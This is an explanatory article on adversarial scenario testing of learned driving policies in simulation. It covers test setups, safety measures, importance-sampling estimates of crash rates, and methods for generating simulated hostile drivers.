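# Adversarial scenario testing of learned driving policies: hostile drivers and unforeseen obstacles

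## What is tested, and why ordinary driving does not test it

Adversarial scenario testing is a way to find out when automated driving software fails. Engineers deliberately construct a dangerous or strange traffic situation, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a test track. They run the software in that situation and record whether it avoids a crash. The vehicle the software drives is called the ego vehicle. An adversary is a simulated road user, or the program controlling one, whose behaviour the testers choose so as to make the ego vehicle fail.

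Adversarial scenario testing matters most for learned driving policies, which are driving programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or in simulation rather than from hand-written rules. An engineer can check a written rule about following distance by reading it, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what the car will do when a truck reverses towards it. Testers therefore have to create that situation and watch what happens.

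### The policies

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of building driving software. A modular system divides the work among sensing, perception, planning and control, while an end-to-end system goes directly from sensor input to driving. Either design can use learning, the simplest form of which is behaviour cloning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer records situations and the action an expert driver took in each, then trains the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's. This policy gets no direct instruction about situations the expert never met, and careful experts seldom come close to a crash. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, lets the policy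 try actions in a simulator and rewards good results.

Policies also differ in their inputs. An object-level planner receives the positions and sizes of surrounding objects, either from the simulator or from a separate perception system. When they come from the simulator, researchers call the planner "privileged", and perception errors cannot explain its crashes. A sensor-based policy works from raw camera or lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). A vision-language-action model is a sensor-based policy that contains a large pretrained language model. This adds general knowledge from text and images and often lets the policy describe the scene in words.

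*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar obstacles, tests the object-level planner PlanT 2.0 alongside several sensor-based policies. TCP uses a single front camera, and TransFuser++ combines cameras with lidar. SimLingo and Orion are vision-language-action models that use one and six cameras, respectively.

### One test, step by step

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the simulated car. The simulator advances in short steps, typically a tenth or a twentieth of a second. Each step runs as follows.

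1. The simulator gives the policy an observation: images, lidar points or a list of objects, along with the ego vehicle's speed and the route to follow.
2. The policy returns a plan, usually a row of points where the vehicle should be over the next few seconds. Some policies output steering and braking commands directly.
3. A controller turns the points into steering, throttle and brake, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly.
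4. The simulator moves everyone else, by rule, by recording or under the control of an adversary.
5. A scoring program checks for collisions, red lights run and other violations, and the next step starts from the new positions.

A policy's errors therefore affect its later inputs. If it drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the camera takes the next image from there, and the policy may drift further because its training data contained no similar view.

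In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded observations and produces a plan that is never carried out. The tester compares the plan with what the human driver did next, commonly as the average distance in metres between planned and recorded positions. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same policies in open loop and in closed loop, where their plans are carried out, and found that the two rankings disagree. UniAD-Base had the lowest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, but completed only 9.5% of the closed-loop routes without a violation. DriveAdapter, with an error of 1.01 metres, completed 30.7%. DriveAdapter also had help in training from an expert model's internal features, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it does show that a small open-loop error does not guarantee good driving. A very large error is still informative. A simple network that sees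 only the ego vehicle's own past motion had an error of 3.64 metres and completed no routes.

The recordings are part of the problem. Jia and colleagues point out that in about 75% of the validation frames in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real driving, the car only has to keep going straight. A program given the car's position and speed but no data about its surroundings can score about as well on nuScenes as elaborate camera-based systems.

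Log replay falls between the two designs. The ego vehicle carries out its plan, but the other road users repeat recorded movements without reacting to it. Their behaviour is realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays close to what the original driver did. If it brakes earlier, the replayed car behind keeps coming and hits it, and the test records a crash that a human driver in that car would probably have avoided. (Jia and colleagues instead use "log-replay" for open-loop testing.) Simulated traffic that does react is often crude too. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators mostly move other vehicles by simple rules or by replay, and the rules reproduce average traffic flow better than the variety of individual drivers.

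### Three simulators

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns. It renders camera and lidar data and adds reactive traffic, so it can test a complete sensor-based policy. Gerstenecker and colleagues call it the de facto standard for closed-loop driving research. Bench2Drive runs on CARLA and has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing one of 44 scenario types.

MetaDrive is lighter and faster, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning and for searches that need many thousands of runs, but its images are much less realistic. It assembles road layouts from building blocks and can also load recorded traffic from real datasets.

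nuPlan starts from real traffic that instrumented cars recorded in several cities. It tests planners in closed loop, with the other road users either replayed or following a simple reactive rule. The simulation represents traffic as boxes on a map and does not render new sensor data, so Jia and colleagues consider it unsuitable for end-to-end policies. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that it lacks a diverse supply of rare events.

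### From a sentence to a runnable scenario

A scenario consists of a road layout, a starting situation and the behaviour of everyone except the ego vehicle over several seconds. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) divides scenarios into three levels of detail, which have become the most common scheme in the field.

The functional scenario describes the situation in words: on a two-lane motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. This description is enough for safety experts to discuss the scenario, but not enough to run it in a simulator.

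The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The ego vehicle might travel at 25 to 35 metres per second and the other car at 20 to 35. The gap between them when the other car crosses the line might be 5 to 60 metres, and the lane change might take 2 to 6 seconds. Conditions can link parameters, for example by requiring the other car to be slower. Each range can also have a probability distribution, which is used later to estimate how often a policy fails.

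A concrete scenario fixes every value: the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 22, with a gap of 20 metres and a lane change in 3 seconds. Testers can run a scenario only when it is specified at this level, and a full test case must also state what the ego vehicle should do.

One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each of the four parameters gives 10,000 runs, and eight parameters would give 100 million. Most of those runs are uneventful, so testers search the parameter ranges instead of running every combination.

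### Measures

Collision rate is the simplest measure, but its meaning depends on the denominator. It can be reported as crashes per million miles in traffic or as crashes per hundred test scenarios, in which case it applies only to the situations the tester picked.

Near misses need finer measures. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car closing on another in the same lane:

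TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

In the concrete cut-in above, TTC when the other car crosses the line is 20 / (30 − 22) = 2.5 seconds. If the car behind is not faster, TTC has no finite value. Testers usually report the lowest TTC reached during a run.

A low TTC is a warning, but it does not establish whether a crash was avoidable. If the other car in the example holds its speed, the ego vehicle must slow by 8 metres per second before it closes the 20-metre gap. This takes gentle braking, at 8² / (2 × 20) = 1.6 metres per second squared. If the policy takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 12 metres and the required deceleration rises to about 2.7 metres per second squared, still well below the 8 or so that a car can manage on dry asphalt.

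Post-encroachment time is suited to cases where two road users' paths cross. It is the time between one of them leaving the patch of road where the paths cross and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the patch 4.0 seconds into the scenario and the car reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. TTC projects current motion forward, whereas post-encroachment time records how close in time the two actually came, after any braking or swerving.

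Tests in CARLA mostly report two summary scores. Success Rate is the share of routes on which the ego vehicle reaches its destination in time and without any violation. Driving Score gives partial credit:

Driving Score = average over all routes of (percentage of route completed × penalty factors)

Each violation multiplies the score by a factor below 1. Jia and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that completes 90% of a route. It scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one, which carries a factor of 0.7, and 44.1 if it runs two. Scores therefore fall sharply on long routes, and every entrant scored below 10 out of 100 on CARLA's official routes of 7 to 10 kilometres in 2024. Bench2Drive adopted short routes in response.

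Policies with similar Driving Scores can differ widely in how many routes they complete cleanly. In the Bench2Drive results, UniAD-Base and a version of TCP had Driving Scores of 37.7 and 36.8, but UniAD-Base completed 9.5% of the routes cleanly and TCP completed 26.8%. Driving Score is also a lenient measure for crash tests. CARLA's standard penalty for hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a policy that hits a car and then finishes the route still gets 60 points.

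### Why mileage is not enough

The alternative to adversarial testing is to drive many miles in real traffic and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below F, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). For a very small F this is practically the same as

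n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion.

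Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they happen more often. The failure-free figure is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Fleets have also grown greatly since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is plenty to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, especially since the differences are large. It is still too little to assess fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a September 2026 article in the French technology press.

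Even with more miles, the evidence would arrive after the vehicles were already on the road, and it would describe the software that drove those miles, which developers keep changing. A mileage total also does not show how often the fleet met a driver on the wrong side of the road or a mattress in its lane, or how well it handled them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the field's turn to scenario-based testing, from 2017 on, to the recognition that road mileage could not prove safety.

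### Rare, unfamiliar and adversarial

Once testers choose the situations themselves, their selection criteria matter. Terms such as "edge case" and "long tail" do not distinguish between three properties that can occur separately.

A policy may have had plenty of practice with situations that are rare in traffic. For example, few drivers run a red light straight into crossing traffic, but this is one of Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types. The benchmark's full training set divides 10,000 clips evenly among those types, or roughly 230 clips each.

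An unfamiliar situation differs from what a given policy met in training. Deer are common on many country roads, but standard CARLA contains no wild animals, so a policy trained only there has never seen one cross. High benchmark scores can hide this weakness because they may come from memory. PlanT 2.0 has a Driving Score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, but as Gerstenecker and colleagues object, the prominent CARLA benchmarks test policies on the same scenarios they trained on.

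An adversarial situation is one selected because a particular policy fails in it, though every movement in it may be ordinary. For example, one policy might brake late when a car cuts in at a gap of 17 metres, while another handles that gap easily and fails elsewhere. If 40% of such scenarios end in a crash, that figure depends on the search as much as on the policy, so it is not a crash rate on the road. Estimating the road rate requires importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that most adversarial generators produce simplistic situations that concentrate too much on how other road users behave. This focus can miss static obstacles, such as a wall across the road.

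Who starts the conflict also matters. The ego vehicle may start it, by turning left across oncoming traffic or merging into a gap that is too small, or another road user may start it, as in the cut-in, and the ego vehicle has to respond. A simulated hostile driver mainly tests the response. A policy could brake well for every aggressor and still pull out in front of a truck, and a test in which it only has to stay in its lane would never reveal that. Benchmarks do not always separate the two kinds of conflict. Bench2Drive's "merging" group contains both unprotected left turns, where the ego vehicle has to choose when to go, and a motorway cut-in, where another car merges. DriveAdapter succeeded on 29% of the routes in that group, but the figure does not show which kind of conflict caused the failures.

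## Estimating how often a policy fails

Many adversarial searches stop once they have found failures. Importance sampling can also use their runs to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic, if the tester knows how likely each scenario is in that traffic and how likely the search was to pick it.

### The estimator

Let x be a scenario, p(x) its probability in ordinary traffic, and c(x) a function that equals 1 if the policy crashes in x and 0 if it does not. The crash rate per trial is

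μ = Σ p(x) c(x)

summed over all scenarios. Plain sampling, or Monte Carlo, draws n scenarios from p, runs them and takes the share that crash. The standard error of that share is √(μ(1 − μ) / n). An error of one in a million is trivial if the policy crashes in one trial out of ten and useless if it crashes in one out of a million, so the error has to be judged relative to μ. For a small μ, the relative standard error is about 1 / √(nμ), and keeping it down to ε takes

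n ≈ 1 / (με²)

trials. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, start from this formula. For a 10% error it gives 100 / μ trials, which is enough to see about 100 crashes.

Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another distribution, q, that makes dangerous ones more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

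μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

The tester therefore draws scenarios from q, weights each crash by p(x) / q(x) and averages over all trials. The expected value of this average is still μ, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is above zero and a crash can happen. Otherwise the average leaves out those crashes.

### A worked case

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one trial out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those trials and never otherwise. The crash rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per trial. Estimating this rate by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ trials.

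Now the tester makes the cut-in happen in half of the trials. Each trial with a cut-in gets the weight 10⁻⁴ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Trials without one have a weight close to 2, but they never crash and add nothing. A crash now occurs in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of trials, and the expected estimate is 0.005 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, as before. The variance of one weighted trial is

0.005 × (2 × 10⁻⁴)² − (10⁻⁶)² ≈ 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁰

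Dividing by μ² = 10⁻¹² gives 199, so a 10% error takes 199 / 0.1² = 19,900 trials. Both tests produce about 100 crashes, but importance sampling takes about 1/5,000 as many trials.

If every trial included the cut-in, the number would halve again. But q would then be zero for every scenario without a cut-in, so the tester would never observe crashes that happen without one.

### Learning where to sample

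The ideal q would draw only scenarios in which the policy crashes, in proportion to their natural probability. Every run would have weight μ, the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can build this distribution without already knowing μ, so practical methods approximate it.

Their own test placed the ego vehicle among five simulated cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks to imitate human drivers recorded there and used the variation among the trained networks as a distribution of driving styles. A scenario consisted of the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 network weights that set the surrounding drivers' style. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold at any point.

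O'Kelly and colleagues found q with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous 1%, shifts q towards those scenarios and repeats. Early rounds don't need to include crashes, because every batch has a most dangerous 1%. In scenarios drawn from the resulting q, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it were about 20% faster. Sampling from q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The gain was modest, probably in part because they kept q close to p. With about 500 variables, large shifts make the weights numerically unstable.

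They also tested a policy that drives from camera images and lidar. For this policy, the importance sampling estimate was lower than the plain estimate at all four TTC thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 19 and 43 dangerous runs per 100,000, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The lower estimates may be due to chance, since the four thresholds overlap, but undersampled failures would produce the same pattern.

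The cross-entropy method relies on a graded measure such as TTC. If the only measure is whether the car crashed, and a good policy almost never crashes, nearly all scenarios score the same and the method cannot rank them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind study by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), instead uses crashes by weaker versions of the same policy from earlier in training, which crash more often. The researchers train a network on those crashes to predict f(x), the probability of failure from starting conditions x. They draw starting conditions from p, keep each one with a probability that rises with f, run the final policy on those they kept and weight the results to correct for this selection.

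The most efficient sampling distribution q is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so starting conditions predicted to be 100 times as likely to end in failure get ten times the sampling, relative to p. Only the relative sizes of the predicted risks affect q, so overstating every risk tenfold leaves it unchanged. If the relative sizes are wrong, the estimate needs more trials, but its expected value stays correct as long as f is above zero everywhere.

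The driving test used the racing simulator TORCS, varied only the shape of the track, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. For the median of five policies, random testing took an average of 1,000 episodes to find one failure, and guided testing took five. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 episodes with guided sampling and 11,000 with random sampling. The gain was about 200-fold for finding a failure but under 15-fold for estimating the rate, because finding a failure takes only one weak spot, while estimating the rate requires sampling all of them.

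This approach assumes that weaker versions of a policy fail in ways related to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues concede that it is insufficient if their failures look nothing alike. In their driving test, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes in training were valid test cases. The final policy crashed on none of them, though it still crashed on other tracks. As a safeguard, they suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

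Uesato and colleagues choose only the starting conditions. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) let an adversary act at every step and update its choices as the estimated risk of each situation changes. In a small grid world where the policy fails about four times in 1,000, their method took 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to mark out the dangerous region, find the most probable points in it and sample around them. They report using 43 times fewer samples for a 10% relative error. A more cautious variant yields an upper bound on the failure rate, which is safe to use for one vehicle, but Arief and colleagues note that it is much less useful for comparing prototypes whose true rates are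 close.

### Long drives among many vehicles

The failure rate is harder to estimate for a long drive in traffic, because each run's weight is a product with one factor for every altered manoeuvre. If the adversary makes ten manoeuvres in a run twice as likely as in real traffic, the weight of that run is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. Another run, with five manoeuvres doubled in likelihood and five halved, has a weight of 1 and counts about a thousand times as much. A few runs with large weights dominate the average, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of altered variables.

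In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) keep the number of factors in the product small. Nearly all traffic in their environment behaves as recorded, and the program alters at most one vehicle at a time, at moments when that vehicle could endanger the ego vehicle. They argue that most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of deaths in motor vehicle crashes.

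1. For every nearby vehicle, the program looks up how often human drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres in a comparable situation.
2. It estimates the probability that each manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. The tester usually cannot see inside the ego vehicle's software, so a simple driver model, the surrogate model, stands in for it.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's criticality. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary, if that total exceeds a threshold.
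4. With probability ε, the adversary's manoeuvre comes from the recorded frequencies. Otherwise the program picks one in proportion to criticality.
5. The program divides the manoeuvre's natural probability by the probability it used, and multiplies the result into the weight of the run.

Because ε is greater than zero, every manoeuvre in the recordings remains possible, and the sum includes every crash that the traffic model allows.

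Feng and colleagues took manoeuvre frequencies from recorded highway driving in Michigan and simulated drives of 400 metres. They tested two policies that take object-level input, one based on standard driver models and one trained by deep reinforcement learning. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, plain sampling needed 44 million drives for the driver-model policy and 141 million for the learned policy. Testing in the adversarial environment needed 87,400 and 23,200 drives, about 500 and 6,000 times fewer. That environment altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres made near the tested vehicle.

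### The curse of rarity and dense reinforcement learning

That environment chose its dangerous moves by a fixed formula. Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set how often the adversary should make its dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Training it runs into what Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two of the paper's authors, call the "curse of rarity".

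The rarity of crashes makes a driving policy harder to train as well as to test. Deep learning copes well with problems that have a huge number of possible states, such as the board game Go, if the training data is informative, but most driving data is not. If one drive in a million contains a crash, a training batch of 1,000 drives has about one chance in 1,000 of containing any. Drives without a crash still change the network's weights, in random directions that cancel out only over a very long training run, and this noise obscures the rare useful signal. The problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because it crashes less often.

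Dense reinforcement learning trains only on critical moments, when some manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles would change the chance of a crash. The program identifies these moments using a deliberately high estimate of the probability of a crash within about the next second. It deletes the other moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so that the reward for a crash goes straight to the decisions that led to it. The simulator still runs every drive in full.

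In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the ego vehicle, and its only task was to cause crashes. Dense learning removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps from the training data. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress using all the data, while the dense version learned to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues prove that deleting these steps does not change the average direction of the learning updates or increase their variance. Under a further assumption, which they defend for early training, the variance shrinks at least in proportion to the share of steps kept.

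Estimating a rate is more demanding, because the adversary must produce crashes with reasonably even weights. On a two-lane highway, again with 400-metre drives and a 30% margin, plain sampling took 190 million drives and the trained environment took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained environment as in ordinary simulated traffic, at 3.2 per 1,000 drives against 1.6 per 10 million. With perfectly even weights, the speed-up would also have been about 20,000-fold, so uneven weights reduced it by nine-tenths. For trips of 25 kilometres, about the length of an average American commute, the speed-up was still about 940-fold.

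### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the modular open-source driving system Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other traffic existed only in a simulator, so the car could crash into it without damage. Roadside units sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and the adversary chose the vehicles' moves as before.

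The crash rate estimate reached a 30% margin after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Feng and colleagues calculate that plain sampling would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, so the speed-up is on the order of 100,000, the top of the range given in the paper.

The track tests by Feng and colleagues are more useful as a demonstration of the procedure than as a measure of how often the car crashes. With the full traffic model, the tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they replaced the model based on recorded driving with a simplified one. The crash rates describe the car's performance in that simplified traffic and are not forecasts for roads in Michigan.

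### Failures the sampling misses

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but a single test can still be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the policy in the worked case has a second weakness. In one trial out of 100,000, the car ahead stops abruptly, and the policy hits it 10% of the time. This adds 10⁻⁶ to the crash rate, bringing the true rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester, who knows only about the cut-in, runs 20,000 trials and forces a cut-in in half of them. In the other half, abrupt stops occur at their natural frequency, so the expected number of stops is 0.1 and the expected number of resulting crashes is 0.01. In 99 tests out of 100, the tester sees no crash from an abrupt stop and reports a rate of about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a 10% margin of error. In the remaining test, one crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about fifty times the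 true rate.

Arief and colleagues warn that underestimates of this kind are extremely hard to detect. In 2023, Feng and colleagues got a crash rate that was too low when they let the adversary learn only from drives it had generated itself. The adversary could not find crashes that follow from manoeuvres it never tried, and training also rewarded it for avoiding crashes with large weights, because these increase the variance. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that makes a dangerous move 1% of the time at critical moments.

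The estimate can also be wrong if the surrogate model drives differently from the vehicle under test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated an overtaking manoeuvre in which a slower car may pull out in front of the ego vehicle. They built the adversarial environment around a surrogate that drives more cautiously than the vehicle under test. The estimate never converged on the true crash rate, because the adversary rarely created situations that were dangerous for the real vehicle but safe for the surrogate.

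Averaging three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative styles fixed the problem for all three vehicles tested, including one driven by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. This sped up testing 27- to 36-fold, or 43- to 46-fold when Yang and colleagues adjusted the mixture to each vehicle. Both ranges are well below the speed-ups of thousands in the earlier studies, though the scenarios differ. The surrogates must also together cover every situation that is critical for the vehicle under test. Yang and colleagues recommend a diverse set, but a tester cannot confirm that it is diverse enough without already knowing where the vehicle fails.

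### What the traffic model leaves out

Even a perfectly executed test measures only the crash rate in simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the adversarial environment gives the same expected result as their simulation of natural driving. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the rate is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated.

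Errors in that distribution carry over directly to the estimated crash rate. If the cut-in in the worked case actually happens in 3 out of 10,000 trials rather than 1, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The 10% margin doesn't reflect this error because it covers only random variation in sampling.

A simulation never counts a hazard that its model gives zero probability, however many runs the tester adds. The published models exclude many hazards this way. In the simulation by O'Kelly and colleagues, every car starts at 10 to 20 metres per second, which rules out a speeding driver who comes up from behind at 30. The environment that Feng and colleagues built in 2021 limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on dry asphalt, so no car ahead makes a full emergency stop. Their data covers only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, at 20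 to 40 metres per second, and the program treats any manoeuvre absent from the recordings as impossible. The simulation contains no pedestrians, debris or animals, and does not test perception.

Testing in simulation limits comparisons with human drivers. Feng and colleagues calculate 1.54 million miles per crash for their learned policy, compared with 479,000 for Americans on highways, and conclude that the policy is safer. But the human figure comes from real roads, where drivers also face hazards the simulation leaves out.

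### The coverage objection

In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an October interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the computer scientist and 2007 Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis raises a more basic objection. He calls an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident technically meaningless. He wants simulated miles tied to real ones, with the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration stated. More fundamentally, he objects that driving has no coverage criterion, a standard for showing that the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. Conventional software has a mature theory of coverage, but without one for driving, he argues, there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. Sifakis has a stake in the matter because he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing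 company that is developing robotaxis, since June 2026.

In real traffic, other drivers would sometimes hit even a faultless car. If a policy drives 10 billion simulated miles without an accident, the simulated drivers probably behave better than real ones.

O'Kelly and colleagues give the best reply on coverage. They doubt any claim of coverage because traffic situations combine in so many ways, so they estimate the probability of failure rather than try to cover every case. Similarly, an opinion poll does not need to reach every voter, because a random sample has a known margin of error whatever the size of the population. A failure rate also accounts for some hazards being much more common than others, which a checklist of covered situations does not. Sifakis's own approach has to deal with combinations too. He would verify about 15 driving manoeuvres one by one and then all together,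 and he acknowledges that the combined step is harder.

Testing a policy against a traffic model avoids the need for a complete list of hazards, but the result then depends on the model, and the driving data behind it may cover too few miles to include rare hazards. The larger of the two Michigan databases behind the 2021 study covers 34.9 million miles. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for failure-free driving, a hazard that never appears in that many miles could still occur up to 8.6 times per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if every occurrence were fatal, the hazard alone would cause almost eight times the American death rate of 2013. Even 271 million miles, Waymo's driverless total in June 2026, would only lower the limit to about that death rate.

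Developers can partly account for hazards missing from their recorded data by extrapolating from near misses, or by adding a hazard by hand and reporting how the crash rate changes with its assumed frequency. Importance sampling cuts the computation needed for simulation by a factor of thousands, but it doesn't speed up the discovery of hazards that nobody has recorded.

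## How simulated hostile drivers are generated

A tester who only wants to find failures, not estimate how often they would happen on the road, does not need the weights used in importance sampling. The search can then be much freer, because the tester does not have to work out how probable each of the adversary's movements is in real traffic. But without the weights, an absurd scenario, such as a car crossing three empty lanes to ram the ego vehicle, counts as much as a realistic one. Every generator of hostile drivers therefore has to make the adversary dangerous while keeping its behaviour plausible. The methods differ in how they do this, what they need to know about the policy and how much computation they take.

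### Danger multiplied by plausibility

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, make the trade-off explicit. Their method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training, includes a generator that starts from nine seconds of recorded traffic. It keeps the first second and gives one other vehicle a new path for the remaining eight. A neural network that has learned from recorded traffic proposes 32 candidate paths and assigns each a probability. A model of this kind, which estimates how likely each movement of a road user is, is called a traffic prior. The generator then applies Bayes' rule:

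P(movement | crash) ∝ P(movement) × P(crash | movement)

Suppose the network proposes only three movements for a car in the next lane.

| Movement | Prior probability | Crash probability | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 6.25% |
| Drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 31.25% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 62.5% |

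The products add up to 0.0144, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The sharp cut-in is the rarest movement in traffic but the most likely to be chosen as a test. A movement with a prior probability of zero would never be chosen, however dangerous it was.

The product is the criticality that Feng and colleagues used in 2021 to draw manoeuvres at random. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure resampling, but it takes the candidate with the highest score. In the example, it would choose the cut-in every time until the policy learned to handle it. If training reduced the crash probability of the cut-in from 0.9 to 0.3, its product would fall to 0.003, and the drifting car would become the next test.

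The generator estimates the crash probabilities geometrically. It stores the paths that the ego vehicle took in its last five runs through the scene, lays each of the 32 candidate paths over each stored path and checks whether the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. An overlap at time step k scores 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.90 at step 10 and 0.45 at step 80, because predictions become less certain with time. The generator then adds up the scores, weighting each by the probability of the stored path under the policy. It doesn't use the policy's internals or run new simulations to choose a path, so one scene takes about 3.3 seconds.

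In theory, the crash probability should reflect how the ego vehicle would respond to the new movement, but this shortcut relies on stored paths, which show how it responded to earlier ones. If the policy brakes as soon as the cut-in begins, the predicted crash may not happen. The adversary cannot adjust to the braking, because it repeats its chosen path whatever the ego vehicle does.

### Searching scenario parameters

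The simplest generators do not need a traffic prior. They search the parameter ranges of a logical scenario, such as the speeds, gap and duration of the cut-in, for values that make the policy fail. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) traces the idea back to 1992, when researchers used a genetic algorithm to find weaknesses in the controllers of autonomous aircraft. An evolutionary search of the cut-in could run as follows.

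1. Draw 50 random cut-ins from the permitted ranges.
2. Run the policy in each one and record the lowest time to collision (TTC).
3. Keep the ten cut-ins with the lowest values.
4. Create 50 new ones by mixing the parameters of the survivors and adding small random changes.
5. Repeat until the policy crashes or the computing budget runs out.

Twenty rounds take 1,000 runs, while the coarse grid of ten values per parameter takes 10,000. As with the cross-entropy method, the score has to be graded and cannot just record whether the car crashed.

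More refined versions change how the program picks the next batch. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, learns which parameters to change together, such as reducing the gap while increasing the difference in speed. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries values where the model predicts danger or its predictions are very uncertain. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves towards the best values that it and the rest of the group have found.

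*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) brings together several of these searches on one platform in CARLA, for eight situations that commonly precede crashes. One generator runs a grid search over rule-based scenarios. Another, Learning-to-Collide, uses reinforcement learning to choose a cyclist's starting position and heading. A third uses particle swarm optimization under explicit constraints.

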